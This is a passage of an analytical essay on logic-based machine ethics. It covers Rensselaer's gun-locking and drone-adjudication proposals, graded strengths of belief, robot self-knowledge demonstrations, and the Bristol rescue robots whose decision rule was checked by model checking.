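In the second simulation the doctrine does provide an override, because the shot kills the gunman and saves four law enforcement officers, so the AI must leave the gun unlocked. On an Apple laptop, the first result took less than a second and the second took 3 seconds. Three seconds is a long wait for an officer under attack, unless the AI finishes the proof before the officer aims. Since the gun locks whenever the prover fails to find an override, a slow proof could leave the officer with a locked gun even when the doctrine permits the shot.

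The word "innocent" also matters, because without it the rule would cover a chess player who sees her opponent's winning plan and blocks it. The paper includes the word when explaining the principle but omits it when summarizing the formula. If the rule does include it, the AI needs some way to tell who is innocent.

### The "pipe dream" objection

Bringsjord and colleagues expected critics to call the idea a "pipe dream". They replied that they had been developing ethical reasoning for well over 15 years and had a working prover and planner, and that the two simulations, though simple, made the idea more credible. They also answered two practical objections. Attackers might use smuggled guns that contain no AI, as in the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, but the group argued that AI connected to sensors across a city could stop them on their way. Hackers might remove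 the AI from a gun, but the group argued that engineers could build the controls into hardware that nobody can alter.

These replies make it plausible that a machine could get from the right facts to the right decision, but they do not explain how it would get those facts. The paper requires the AI to be able to come to know or believe, at any time, what any human intends to do with a weapon. In the simulations, the prover started from formulas about what people knew and intended, so no program had to infer this from observing a man sitting in a car.

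Because mass shootings are rare, even a low error rate could make most locks mistaken. Suppose that a mass shooting begins one in every million times somebody picks up a gun. Suppose also that the AI recognizes all of these cases but misreads one in a thousand of the others. It would then lock about 1,000 guns by mistake for each one it locked correctly. A mistaken lock would be a nuisance at a shooting range, but someone defending herself could die because of it.

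The paper's other suggestion is that an AI could refuse to let a car start if the driver's blood alcohol is above 0.08 per cent. Drunk drivers caused more than 10,000 deaths in the United States in 2017. This proposal is easier to defend because a sensor can measure alcohol and the rule does not depend on anyone's intentions.

### Five strengths of belief

The group's way of representing doubt comes from *Strength Factors* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017). *Strength Factors* takes five levels of belief from Roderick Chisholm, the philosopher whose 1963 puzzle about broken duties posed a problem for standard deontic logic.

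| Level | Name | When a belief has this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Withholding judgement is not more reasonable than believing |
| 2 | Some presumption in favour | Believing is more reasonable than believing the opposite |
| 3 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Believing is more reasonable than withholding judgement |
| 4 | Evident | It meets level 3, and only certain beliefs are more reasonable |
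| 5 | Certain | It meets level 3, and no belief is more reasonable |

Chisholm left "more reasonable" undefined, but a program needs a definition. If two statements both have probabilities, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare those. If not, and the agent can prove both statements, the one with the easier proof is more reasonable, where "easier" might mean shorter or faster. If the agent can't prove both, the one that requires the smaller change to the agent's axioms is more reasonable.

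They illustrate the last method with a murder. A detective knows that either Alice or Bob is the killer, that the killer owned the gun at the time, and that Alice owned it earlier. The detective can conclude that Alice did it by assuming only that she kept the gun, whereas blaming Bob requires adding an event, such as a sale. This creates some presumption that Alice is the killer. But a smaller change is not always more likely. If Alice ran a gun shop, she might well have sold the gun, and the detective would need an axiom about gun shops to take that into account.

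A conclusion is as strong as its weakest premise. The 2017 system also forbids combining premises that are more than two levels apart in strength.

### Two reports about one dose

In a small invented example of these rules, a robot has to decide whether to bring H2, the hospital patient in pain, her evening dose. It sees that her pill cup is full and believes this at level 4. Its designers assigned level 3 to the rule that a full cup means an untaken dose. The weaker premise has level 3, so the robot believes at level 3 that H2 has not taken her dose.

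A visitor then says that H2 has taken her dose. In the group's logic, testimony shows only what the speaker believes, so the robot also needs a rule that visitors are right about such things. The designers have given this rule level 2, so the conclusion also gets level 2. The argument that H2 has not taken her dose is stronger and defeats this one, so the robot prepares to bring the medication.

Before it does so, a nurse reports that H2 took the dose and that she then refilled the cup. The rule about full cups does not apply to refilled ones, so the first argument no longer works. If the designers have given level 3 to the rule that nurses are right about medication, the robot now believes at level 3 that H2 has taken her dose, and it keeps the medication. Logicians call this reasoning defeasible because new information can overturn a conclusion. In ordinary first-order logic, by contrast,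 adding an axiom never makes a provable statement unprovable.

The robot's first decision depended on giving full cups a higher level than visitors. If the designers had reversed those levels, the visitor would have taken precedence, and every inference would still have followed the rules.

Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues (2024), in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, apply the same idea to the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find the prize behind it. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a different, empty door and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins in two cases out of three, but most people see no reason to switch. The argument for switching counts the cases and reaches level 4. The argument for staying needs the premise that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize, and the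 only support for that premise is that many people say so. Bringsjord and colleagues rate this as "more likely than not", and the argument for switching defeats the argument for staying.

### The drones at the old hospital

The second proposal of 2021 applies strengths to a military decision. In Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, soldiers learn that terrorists may be using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians. The soldiers want to know whether they are permitted to destroy the building, which may have civilians inside. Two drones and a wall-penetrating radar examine it and report to a program called the adjudicator, which has to recommend an action and justify it.

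The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect. The paper treats the other conditions as settled and leaves open only F2, the requirement that the good effects outweigh the bad by enough. F2 holds if people inside are planning an attack and none of them is a civilian. The adjudicator uses background axioms to infer what each report implies about F2, then compares the reports.

| Time | New report | Implication for F2 | Strength of belief that F2 fails |
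|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | The high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | Fails | 3 |
| t2 | Because of a bug, the low-altitude drone finds a person both inside and not inside | No verdict | 2 |
| t3 | The radar finds two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Holds | 1 |
| t4 | The repaired low-altitude drone looks through a window and sees civilians with a car engine | Fails | 3 |

Because the adjudicator ends with a level 3 belief that F2 fails, it recommends against destroying the building. Its reasoning took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds per report, or about 13 seconds in total.

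This scenario assigns strengths to beliefs by counting agents. A belief has level 1 if at least one other agent holds it, level 2 if more agents hold it than deny it, level 3 if, in addition, more agents hold it than withhold judgement, and level 4 if every agent holds it. The printed definitions swap levels 2 and 3, but that order does not produce the published results. The order given here does, and it is also the order in *Strength Factors*.

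Bringsjord and colleagues say that they implemented only part of the reasoning in ShadowProver. The drones and radar were formulas written for the prover. They anticipate the objection that their work ignores perception. They agree that they "took liberties" in assuming perception, but reply that logic-based systems start reasoning only after something else has turned sensor data into formulas. They hope others will supply this part, which they call "outside our forte". Their paper therefore addresses disagreement between reports but not how each report came about.

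Even so, some of the reports involve questionable inferences. The high-altitude drone detects nobody and concludes that nobody is there, on the grounds that it is a state-of-the-art device for such scans. Both later reports find people inside, so the drone's verdict is wrong, but the adjudicator still counts it to the end.

### Votes that should not count

According to one of the two reports against F2 at t4, the building is empty, and according to the other, it contains civilians. At most one of them can be true, but the adjudicator adds them together because F2 fails either way. If it discarded the high-altitude drone's report, one agent would report that F2 holds and another that it fails, and each belief would have only level 1. The level 3 belief would be gone, but the building would probably still be safe because the doctrine requires positive support for F2.

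The result could reverse if the soldiers sent a second radar instead of the high-altitude drone. The second radar would detect the same two people bent over the same object and, like the first, report a weapon. Two agents would then report that F2 holds and one that it fails, so the adjudicator would believe at level 3 that F2 holds. The paper does not specify how strong that belief would have to be before the soldiers could destroy the building. If level 3 were enough, two radars with the same weakness would override the only agent that had looked through the window.

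Agreement among drones is weaker evidence if they share a fault. Suppose three drones are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are wrong about 1.5 per cent of the time when all three agree. If they share a faulty sensor and always err together, they always agree and are wrong 20 per cent of the time. The adjudicator gives a unanimous verdict level 4 in both cases. The same problem arises when one agent passes a report on to another, which the paper allows, because the adjudicator may then count one observation twice.

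The paper discusses an objection to combining verdicts, based on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved, roughly, that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. The authors reply that their adjudicator is a "benevolent dictator", and that the other agents submit arguments as well as verdicts, so a stronger argument can defeat a weaker one. This is a reasonable reply for a system that compares arguments, but the definition of strength in the drone scenario only counts agents. Applied to the Monty Hall problem, that definition would favour the popular wrong answer.

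### Strengths and error rates

Engineers can check whether probabilities are calibrated. If a camera assigns a probability of 98 per cent to many statements, about 98 per cent of them should turn out to be true. Engineers could try the same with strengths by counting how many of a robot's level 4 beliefs are true. This would be useful, but the result would not apply to every level 4 belief.

One reason is that a conclusion gets the strength of its weakest premise, so a conclusion from ten level 4 premises has level 4, just like a conclusion from one. But as with the soda-can robot's sensors, ten premises are less likely to all be true than one is, unless all the errors happen together. Using the weakest-premise rule amounts to assuming this best case.

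The starting levels are also a problem. In the 2017 system every perception had level 5. In the appendix to the adjudication paper, Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues lower this to level 4 and reserve level 5 for mathematics, because what an agent perceives may be an illusion. The rule still gives a clear view and a poor one the same level. Other beliefs get their levels from probabilities, the resources their proofs require or the number of agents, and level 3 beliefs from different sources need not be equally reliable.

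Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give an extreme example, a lottery with a trillion tickets of which exactly one wins. Their agent believes of each ticket that it will lose. The chance of error is one in a trillion, yet their derivation gives this belief only level 2, the same as a belief that is barely more likely than not. Combining these beliefs gives a level 2 belief that no ticket will win, while the agent is certain, at level 5, that one will. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this resolves the paradox because the two beliefs are too far apart in level to combine.

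But they also prove that a belief at a higher level counts as a belief at every lower level. The agent therefore believes at level 2 both that some ticket will win and that none will. By the definition of level 2, each belief is more reasonable than the other, which their system does not allow. They describe the system as a work in progress, and a later version could remove this conflict, but it would need more than a limit on combining distant levels.

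Levels are also hard to use in decisions about harm. A 5 per cent chance of killing 20 civilians is one expected death, which a commander can compare with the expected benefits. The commander can't do this calculation with a level such as "some presumption in favour". F2 adds up gains and losses, so it would need probabilities, or at least a rule for how much harm each level of doubt permits.

The group prefers levels partly because lay people have difficulty understanding raw probabilities, according to research cited in *Strength Factors*. People may understand a robot better when it reports a belief as "beyond reasonable doubt" than when it reports 0.93. It is also hard to assign a sensible probability to a nested belief, such as one person's belief about what another believes. The 2017 system uses probabilities where they exist, so designers could calibrate the sensors first and convert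 the results into levels only for the explanation.

### What a proof guarantees when the premises are only likely

In the 2006 method, a valid proof meant that the conclusion was true if the axioms were. The adjudicator starts from facts about what other agents believe, and its conclusion can be false even when all of these facts are true. For example, the radar did report a weapon, but the object was a car engine. No prover can find this kind of mistake, because every step follows the rules.

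In the adjudication paper, Bringsjord and colleagues nevertheless describe the goal of their method as a machine that people can formally verify "to always act in accordance with an ethical theory". They also call an inference by analogy "watertight" if it correctly follows its rule, meaning that a program can check its form, as it can for a deduction. These checks let investigators trace a bad decision to a particular report or rule. But unlike a valid deduction, an analogy with the right form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. For the drones, "provably correct" therefore means that the adjudicator formed the belief its rules prescribe. Finding out how often such beliefs are true would require testing the drones.

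Neither 2021 paper removes the limitation that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admitted in 2017, that their double-effect formalization was "devoid of any mechanisms for handling uncertainty". The gun-locking paper uses no strengths. The adjudication paper applies them to F2 but treats the agent's intentions and the other conditions as known. Its reduced calculus has operators for belief and common knowledge but none for intention or obligation. An appendix adds strengths to the beliefs and knowledge of a fuller calculus, but the added rules do not specify how strongly a robot must believe that it is in a situation before that situation's duties apply.

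A simpler logic may be easier to automate. In *Modal logic for reasoning about uncertainty and confusion*, Bílková, Ferguson and Kozhemiachenko (2025) formalize statements such as "I think that my wallet is in the drawer rather than elsewhere". Checking whether a formula is valid in their logic is PSPACE-complete, so a program can always finish the check eventually, which is not true of the group's calculi.

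### Live cameras and fog

The group did use live sensor data in the 2024 paper, though not for an ethical decision. Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues gave their robot PERI.2 a puzzle in which it had to place nine coloured shapes on a three-by-three board. The robot read the clues through its cameras. One clue left four possible squares for a blue shape. The robot used the other clues to prove which square was correct, then put the shape there.

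The same paper repeats the drone scenario with a more detailed model of attention and perception, but in a simulated grid world. A dust cloud replaces the software bug and blocks the low-altitude drone's view. When the dust clears, the drone sees two men working harmlessly on an engine.

The researchers also tested PERI.2 with a fog machine, which hid three of the clues. The robot could no longer prove where the pieces belonged, so it failed to solve the puzzle. Strengths of belief could not make up for the hidden clues, because the robot cannot form even a weak premise from a clue its cameras cannot see.

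## The Rensselaer robot demonstrations: what small hand-built scenarios show

PERI.2's puzzle had a known answer, and the Rensselaer group has long built machines to pass tests of this kind, an approach it calls Psychometric AI. According to an overview by the group's laboratory, the RAIR Lab, it uses tests of human intelligence as a guide for measuring progress. Two demonstrations from 2015 show how such a test works and how much of it the designers supply. Both use DCEC*, a version of the deontic cognitive event calculus with a special symbol for an agent's thoughts about itself.

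### Three robots and five pills

The philosopher Luciano Floridi devised the pill test. Each of three robots receives one of five pills. Three are placebos, and two are "dumbing pills" that leave a robot unable to speak. Two robots get dumbing pills and the third, R3, gets a placebo. A person then asks the robots which pill each one received and accepts only an answer that comes with a proof.

Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, ran the test first in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulator that works like a simple computer game. They gave R3 five axioms:

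1. It is common knowledge that a robot that takes a dumbing pill says nothing afterwards.
2. R3 knows that it takes either a dumbing pill or a placebo, and not both.
3. R3 knows the order of the five moments in the test.
4. If a robot knows that p implies q, and knows p, then it knows q.
5. If a robot knows that p implies not-q, and knows q, then it knows not-p.

The experimenter drops a pill on each robot and types a formula that asks whether R3 knows that it did not take a dumbing pill. The prover finds no proof, so R3 displays the message "I don't know". The program then adds a sixth formula, that R3 knows that it has itself just said this. The experimenter types the same query again, and now three lines are enough:

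1. R3 knows that it spoke, by the added formula.
2. R3 knows that if it had taken a dumbing pill, it would not have spoken, by axiom 1.
3. R3 knows that it did not take a dumbing pill, from lines 1 and 2 by axiom 5.

This proof does not depend on which words R3 used, so "good morning" would have worked as well. It needs Axiom 2 only if R3 must add that its pill was a placebo.

The physical version used three Nao robots, small humanoids that can talk. A tap on a sensor in the head replaced the pill, and the researchers secretly muted two of the robots. All three failed to find a proof and tried to say so, but only one made a sound. It heard itself, updated its axioms, found the proof and announced that it now knew the answer.

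The physical robots therefore sensed a tap, a question and a voice. The simulated R3 did not hear anything. The sixth formula stood in for hearing, which Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge is a complex perceptual process that they did not model. Bringsjord told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness*, that the test requires input in natural language and in real time. The paper describes a program that turned the English question into a query, using two supplied assumptions about what the questioner meant. Generating the other formulas from English was still a next step.

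The set-up also excluded the most likely mistake, which is for a robot to take another's voice for its own. The paper notes that the voice R3 hears might belong to another agent that sounds just like it. Three Naos could easily sound alike, but two were muted, so only R3 could be heard. If the researchers had muted only one, that robot might have tried to speak, heard a neighbour say "I don't know" and taken the voice for its own. It would then have proved, with every step correct, the false conclusion that it had not taken a dumbing pill. The paper does not describe such a run. Its axioms also leave out pills that wear off and loudspeakers that break.

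### A test of self-knowledge

The pill test concerns what a robot knows about itself, not what it ought to do. None of the axioms contains an obligation, and a wrong answer would harm nobody. Bringsjord and colleagues connect the test to ethics by arguing that a morally competent agent must be able to think about itself. For example, if a man threatens to shoot you unless you steal a candy bar, you must be able to judge that he is to blame and you are not. But they say they have not yet fully worked out what part such first-person formulas play in moral reasoning.

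They do not claim that the robots are self-conscious either. Bringsjord believes that no machine can be, and the paper covers only the logical structure of self-consciousness. Some news reports were less careful, and REINS's *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, called them a "gross exaggeration". It pointed out that the robots only had to apply well-known patterns of reasoning and remember what they had said.

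The test is still relevant to proof-checked robots, because a rule often identifies an agent by description. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar through a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realized he was that shopper. He had believed that the shopper was making a mess, but only the thought "I am making a mess" gave him a reason to check his own cart. Similarly, a rule that the nearest robot must answer a patient's call has no effect on a robot that does not know it is the nearest.

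When the Naos failed to find a proof, one of them took in a new fact, tried again and acted on the result. Every proof-checked robot must be able to do this.

### The hijacked robot

*Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, by Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, deals more directly with ethics. Its robot, R, has an obligation to help injured comrades, but a hacker has infected it with a virus that makes R attack anyone it intends to help. In the simulator, R can give a wounded man a medical kit or push him over a ledge into a pit of lava.

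The axioms specify the effects of helping, attacking and shutting down. Under these axioms, an agent who performs an action knowing its effects also intends it. This is meant to capture the distinction people make between intentional and unintentional acts when they assign blame. The paper mentions a Canadian who was acquitted of murder because he had apparently been asleep at the time.

In two of the three runs, R has extra axioms about owning its actions. Roughly, an outcome counts as R's own doing if R intended the action, sees itself performing it and knows of nothing else that would have caused the outcome. If R sees itself doing something it did not intend, it switches itself off.

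| Virus | Ownership axioms | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Active | No | R attacks the man, and the axioms imply that it intended both to help and to harm him |
| Active | Yes | R detects the hijacking and shuts itself down |
| Absent | Yes | R helps the man |

For simplicity, the paper's axioms have all agents perceive everything that happens, so its reasoning does not depend on any sensor. The group had not yet checked the proofs by computer when it wrote the paper, but promised to do so before the conference where the paper was to appear.

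The designers also decided what the virus could do. It controls R's movements but not its perception, its reasoning or its record of its own intentions. A virus that inserted a false intention to attack would pass the ownership check. Under the axioms, R can carry out an intention only if its action system is free. This is why the hijacked robot cannot help the man, and it would seem to prevent the shutdown too, since shutting down is also an action. Bello and colleagues add the shutdown as a failsafe, which has to work even while the virus is in control. In a real robot, the hardware determines whether an attacker can reach the shutdown switch.

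The simulation also leaves out ordinary accidents, such as a robot dropping what it is carrying. If this happened to R, it would see itself do something it had not intended, and it might shut down beside a man who needed its help. In the simulation, every movement comes from either R's intentions or the virus, so there are no false alarms.

The group built other simulations of self-control. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2014) formalizes akrasia, or weakness of will. Its example is Jones, who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out, and does not want to, but gives in when he is in pleasant company. In the robot version, which the RAIR Lab describes, a robot has captured an enemy soldier, and its designers have given it both a desire to hurt him and a duty not to. The robot reasons that hurting the prisoner would mean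 acting against its own better judgement, so it concludes that it must not.

In another simulation, a robot with one medical kit has to help two injured soldiers. It recognizes the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the kit in half. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose one of the soldiers. Dividing the kit is a good idea if half a kit can treat a wound, but somebody has to tell the robot whether half is enough.

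### Micro-worlds in earlier AI

Researchers have known since the 1970s that success in small, hand-built settings can mislead. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had recommended studying intelligence in micro-worlds so that researchers would not have to deal with all of everyday life at once. The best-known result was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd finished around 1970. It moved blocks and pyramids on a simulated table in response to typed English. It could ask which pyramid the user meant and explain why it had moved a block. Many people saw it as a first step towards a program that understood ordinary language.

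Later researchers found the next steps very hard, partly because the possible combinations of objects multiply as a micro-world grows. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, blamed this "combinatorial explosion" for much of the field's disappointment.

The other reason was a lack of knowledge. A user could tell SHRDLU that he owned certain blocks, and it would answer questions about what he owned. But the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon observed that it tested for ownership only by looking for a tag. It had no information about how owners can lend, sell or lose things, because nothing on the table required this. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded that researchers can't gradually enlarge a micro-world into the real one, because even simple everyday situations depend on background knowledge that nobody has listed. Winograd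 later accepted much of this criticism.

Some of the methods did last. Researchers working on Shakey, a robot that pushed blocks around a few specially prepared rooms, developed a search algorithm called A*, which route planners and computer games still use. An idea developed in a micro-world may well transfer, but a program's success there is poor evidence that the whole program will.

In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis proposed a general remedy for brittle systems: they should notice when something is amiss, assess the anomaly and guide a solution into place. The hijacked robot does this on a very small scale, with one kind of anomaly to notice and one response.

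### What the two demonstrations support

A demonstration of this kind could support three claims: that a logic can express a concept, that a program can find the proof, and that the method works in an open setting, where the designers have not chosen every relevant fact.

The evidence is strongest for what the logic can express. DCEC* has different formulas for "R3 knows that R3 spoke" and "R3 knows that it itself spoke", and the sixth formula expresses the second. One example is enough to show that a logic can state something. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* makes the stronger claim that the calculus can represent self-referential statements in ways that no other computational logic can. Passing the pill test cannot show this, because the test involved no other logic.

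The pill test also supports the claim that a program can find the proof, because the group checked the result with its own prover. But the problem was very easy. The designers chose the form of axiom 5 to simplify this inference, and they expected later robots to need ready-made proof methods. The trolley simulations, which used many more formulas, are better evidence. The paper on the hijacked robot offers proofs for a person to follow but does not show that a prover could find them.

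Neither demonstration shows whether the method works in an open setting. The researchers had arranged the Naos' room so that one sound could have only one explanation, though the use of physical machines in a real room makes their success look more general than the simulated version. Bello and colleagues describe their own results as "relatively minor" compared with what remains to be done, and Bringsjord and colleagues call the overall goal "Brobdingnagian".

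### How other researchers evaluate ethical machines

Rensselaer is not unusual in relying on small scenarios. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers, selected from eight databases and related literature, that built an ethical machine or described one in enough detail to build it. It reports that over half of the papers gave either no evaluation or an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were split about equally between tests and formal proofs. Counting the entries in the survey's classification table gives slightly different proportions; the table has 50 entries because one paper describes two systems.

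| Evaluation | Entries |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Informal, such as example scenarios | 14 |
| Test against the judgements of experts or laypeople, or against laws | 15 |
| Proof | 9 |
| Test and proof | 1 |

By this standard the Rensselaer group does better than most. The 2017 paper on the doctrine of double effect and a 2012 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues are among the nine papers with proofs. The 2017 paper also included its source code, which the survey found was rare.

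Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a proof assumes a correct and widely accepted specification, and that researchers still need other evaluation to check whether the system acts as expected in different cases. They also found that about three in four systems needed a person to prepare the input by hand, so supplying the formula in the pill test was typical of the field.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) compared ten systems. Researchers had tested one only in user studies, three only in simulations, and two in both. The other four had neither kind of test, though one had been checked with formal verification, which the comparison has no column for. The most popular evaluation method was to give the machine a dilemma and see whether it resolved it in the desired way, and the most popular dilemma was the trolley problem.

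Both surveys found that the field had no accepted test cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that researchers don't agree on the tasks or the correct answers, and have few data sets. Without shared tests, a group usually has to invent its own scenario, and it naturally chooses one that its system can represent. Nallur expects researchers to keep using dilemmas until someone proposes another objective method.

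Not all of the more recent surveys allow a comparison of numbers. A 2024 review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, described Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey as the only systematic one in the field. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, treat evaluation as one of the three main parts of machine ethics and separate a system's computational efficiency from its ethical performance. They aim for a representative rather than exhaustive overview, so their selection cannot show whether the proportions have changed. Krah and Tröschel (2026) have since published an updated survey of implementations, *Trends and challenges in machine ethics*.

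Shared tests now exist for language models, but many don't test how a model acts. *EEFA* (2026) objects that benchmarks such as ETHICS and MoralBench have a model label scenarios instead of acting in them. *ABHBench* (2026) makes a similar objection to text-based scenarios and recommends games, where choices have consequences.

One benchmark of that sort is MACHIAVELLI, which is built from text adventure games. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) uses it to compare the same agents with and without a moral component. A language model prompted to behave ethically did slightly worse on deception but better on every other moral measure. The hijacking simulations also compare a robot with and without its ownership axioms, but Bello and colleagues wrote both the axioms and the only situation in which they tried them. The games in MACHIAVELLI were not written to suit a particular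 agent.

### Simplified cases as experiments

Defenders of small scenarios can reply that all experiments simplify. A physicist studying gravity removes the air so that a feather and a hammer fall together, and the result is still valid even though it ignores wind. The group's two trolley scenarios, the switch and the push, are similar, since only the condition about means separates them. Moral psychologists use trolley problems for the same reason. Tolmeijer and colleagues also accept that informal evaluation may be justified when the main aim is to build a theory.

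This defence works well for the claim about expression. A logic that cannot distinguish the switch from the push when everything else is equal will not distinguish them in a busy hospital. A simple case can therefore show that a formalization is wrong, and show it more clearly than a realistic case, where a bad result might have many causes.

The comparison with trolley experiments works less well for the claim about open settings. A psychologist writes the trolley story but not the participants' answers, so the answers can surprise her. The Rensselaer designers wrote the situation, the rules and the facts that the robot would receive. The prover could still have failed or found a contradiction, so the simulations do test the axioms and the software. But they cannot show that the designers overlooked something about the world, because the simulated world contains only what the designers put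 in it.

Even in psychology, where trolley problems are popular, their results may not carry over to real decisions. In a 2018 experiment, Dries Bostyn and colleagues told participants that five mice would receive an electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock one other mouse instead. No mouse was shocked. The participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

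Physicists deal with this problem by putting back what they removed. After measuring a fall in a vacuum, they can add air and measure the difference. The Rensselaer group could do the same by giving the hijacked robot an arm that sometimes slips, or by muting one Nao instead of two. Researchers who had not written the axioms could choose the changes, since they would be more likely to think of something the axioms leave out. The RAIR Lab already made PAGI World freely available, partly so that others could compare their own systems on its tasks.

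## The Bristol rescue robots: a verified decision rule on moving machines

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that simulates the consequences of each of its possible actions and picks the one that looks best for any humans nearby. It does not prove anything before it acts. In experiments, small differences between runs determined whether it saved two other robots, one or neither. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, later worked with Alan Winfield to verify the rule behind these choices, so readers can compare a proof about the rule with what the robots did.

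### Predicting who will fall

The rescuer, A, is a small wheeled robot that drives towards a goal in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. A square hole, 60 centimetres wide, lies in its way. Another robot, H, stands in for a human. H cannot detect the hole and drives straight at it, but it steers away from obstacles, so A can rescue H by getting in front of it.

The experiment largely avoided the problem of perception. The researchers gave A the position of the virtual hole, and a tracking system reported where the robots were. A assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed.

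Every half second, a program called the consequence engine simulates the next ten seconds for each of A's options and scores the danger. In the paper's illustration, a safe outcome scores 0, a slow collision 4 and a fall 10.

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here that is "ahead right", so A accepts a collision to prevent a fall.

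The real robots ran a rougher version of this rule. Their program gave each action a single score combining A's progress towards its goal with the danger to everyone, and A took the action with the best score.

### Thirty-three dilemmas

On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When the researchers added H, A rescued it in every run, though they do not state how many runs there were. They then added a third robot, H2, and started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), a post by Winfield, gives the results of 33 runs:

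| Robots rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

A had enough time to save one of them even in the runs where it saved neither. Winfield saw on the videos that A dithered. It set off towards one robot, detected the other almost immediately and changed course, and went back and forth until both were out of reach. A did better when chance broke the tie. If one robot started slightly early, for example, A detected that danger first and sometimes completed the rescue before the other robot needed help.

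The consequence engine runs a new simulation every half second and keeps no memory of its last choice. This helps when only H is in danger, because each simulation corrects the errors of the one before. But when two robots are in danger, it also means A can abandon a rescue it has begun.

Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide it. That is a good reason for not ranking the victims. But a rule to finish whichever rescue it starts could also have stopped A from dithering, and it would not require anyone to judge whose life matters more. Similarly, in one of the Rensselaer simulations, the robot with a single medical kit forces itself to pick one of the two injured soldiers.

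A proof-checked robot could also dither between the two rescues. Both would be permissible, and proving this would not establish that the robot must finish one before starting the other.

### What the model checker proved

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified the decision rule by model checking in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. A model checker takes a model of a system with a finite number of states and tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run. If the property fails, the checker has found a run that breaks it.

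The physical arena has infinitely many possible positions, so Dennis and colleagues replaced it with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. They also rewrote the consequence engine in Java, because their model checker, AJPF, works on Java programs. AJPF runs the program itself, which avoids the risk that a separate model of the program would be inaccurate. But it ran the new Java version, not the Python code that had controlled the robots.

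Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot on the grid always reached its goal. They could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could move only in straight lines. They did prove that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall in.

They had not expected this to hold for both humans, since the robot would have to abandon one if both were in danger at once. It held because the robot always moved first to a far corner, so whenever both were in danger, the hole blocked its path to human 2 and the condition did not apply. A second model checker, PRISM, which calculates probabilities, found that human 1 never fell in and that human 2 did so with probability 0.71875.

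Dennis and colleagues then checked the consequence engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each one lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human falls, the robot falls, a human is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 yes-or-no facts and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and AJPF explored them all. In simplified notation, this property held every time:

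Selected(a₁) ∧ HumanFalls(a₁) → HumanFalls(a₂) ∧ HumanFalls(a₃) ∧ HumanFalls(a₄)

The engine therefore selects an action that lets a human fall only if every alternative would too. Similar proofs for the other outcomes confirmed that the engine gives humans priority over the robot.

The whole prototype took less than a week to build. The paper does not report how many states the checker visited or how long it ran, so it gives no indication of how well the method would scale to a larger arena.

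### A correct choice every half second

Suppose that A applied the verified rule in the arena and stood midway between H and H2. Driving towards one would let the other fall. Every option leads to a fall, so the property allows A to choose either. A sets off towards H. Half a second later the options are still equally bad, and A may turn towards H2. After several turns A can reach neither. Every option then leads to two falls, so the property holds whatever A does.

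Each choice is correct by the verified standard, yet both robots end up in the hole. The proof covers each choice separately, so it does not rule out dithering, which is a fault in a series of choices. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The engine simulates a single action, so it cannot detect that an action may lead to a situation where only unethical options remain. The verified property also treats one fall and two falls as the same outcome.

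The conditional property about safe paths fares worse. It was true on the grid, but it would be false of the physical robots, because A had time to reach one of them in the 14 failed runs and still let it fall. This does not contradict the proof, which was about a different world:

| | Arena | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuer's movement | at most 1 metre in 10 seconds | any square in one step |
| Humans' movement | steadily towards the hole | a 50% chance of a step towards it |
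| Choosing an action | one combined score | strict priorities |
| Both humans fall | 14 of 33 runs | never |

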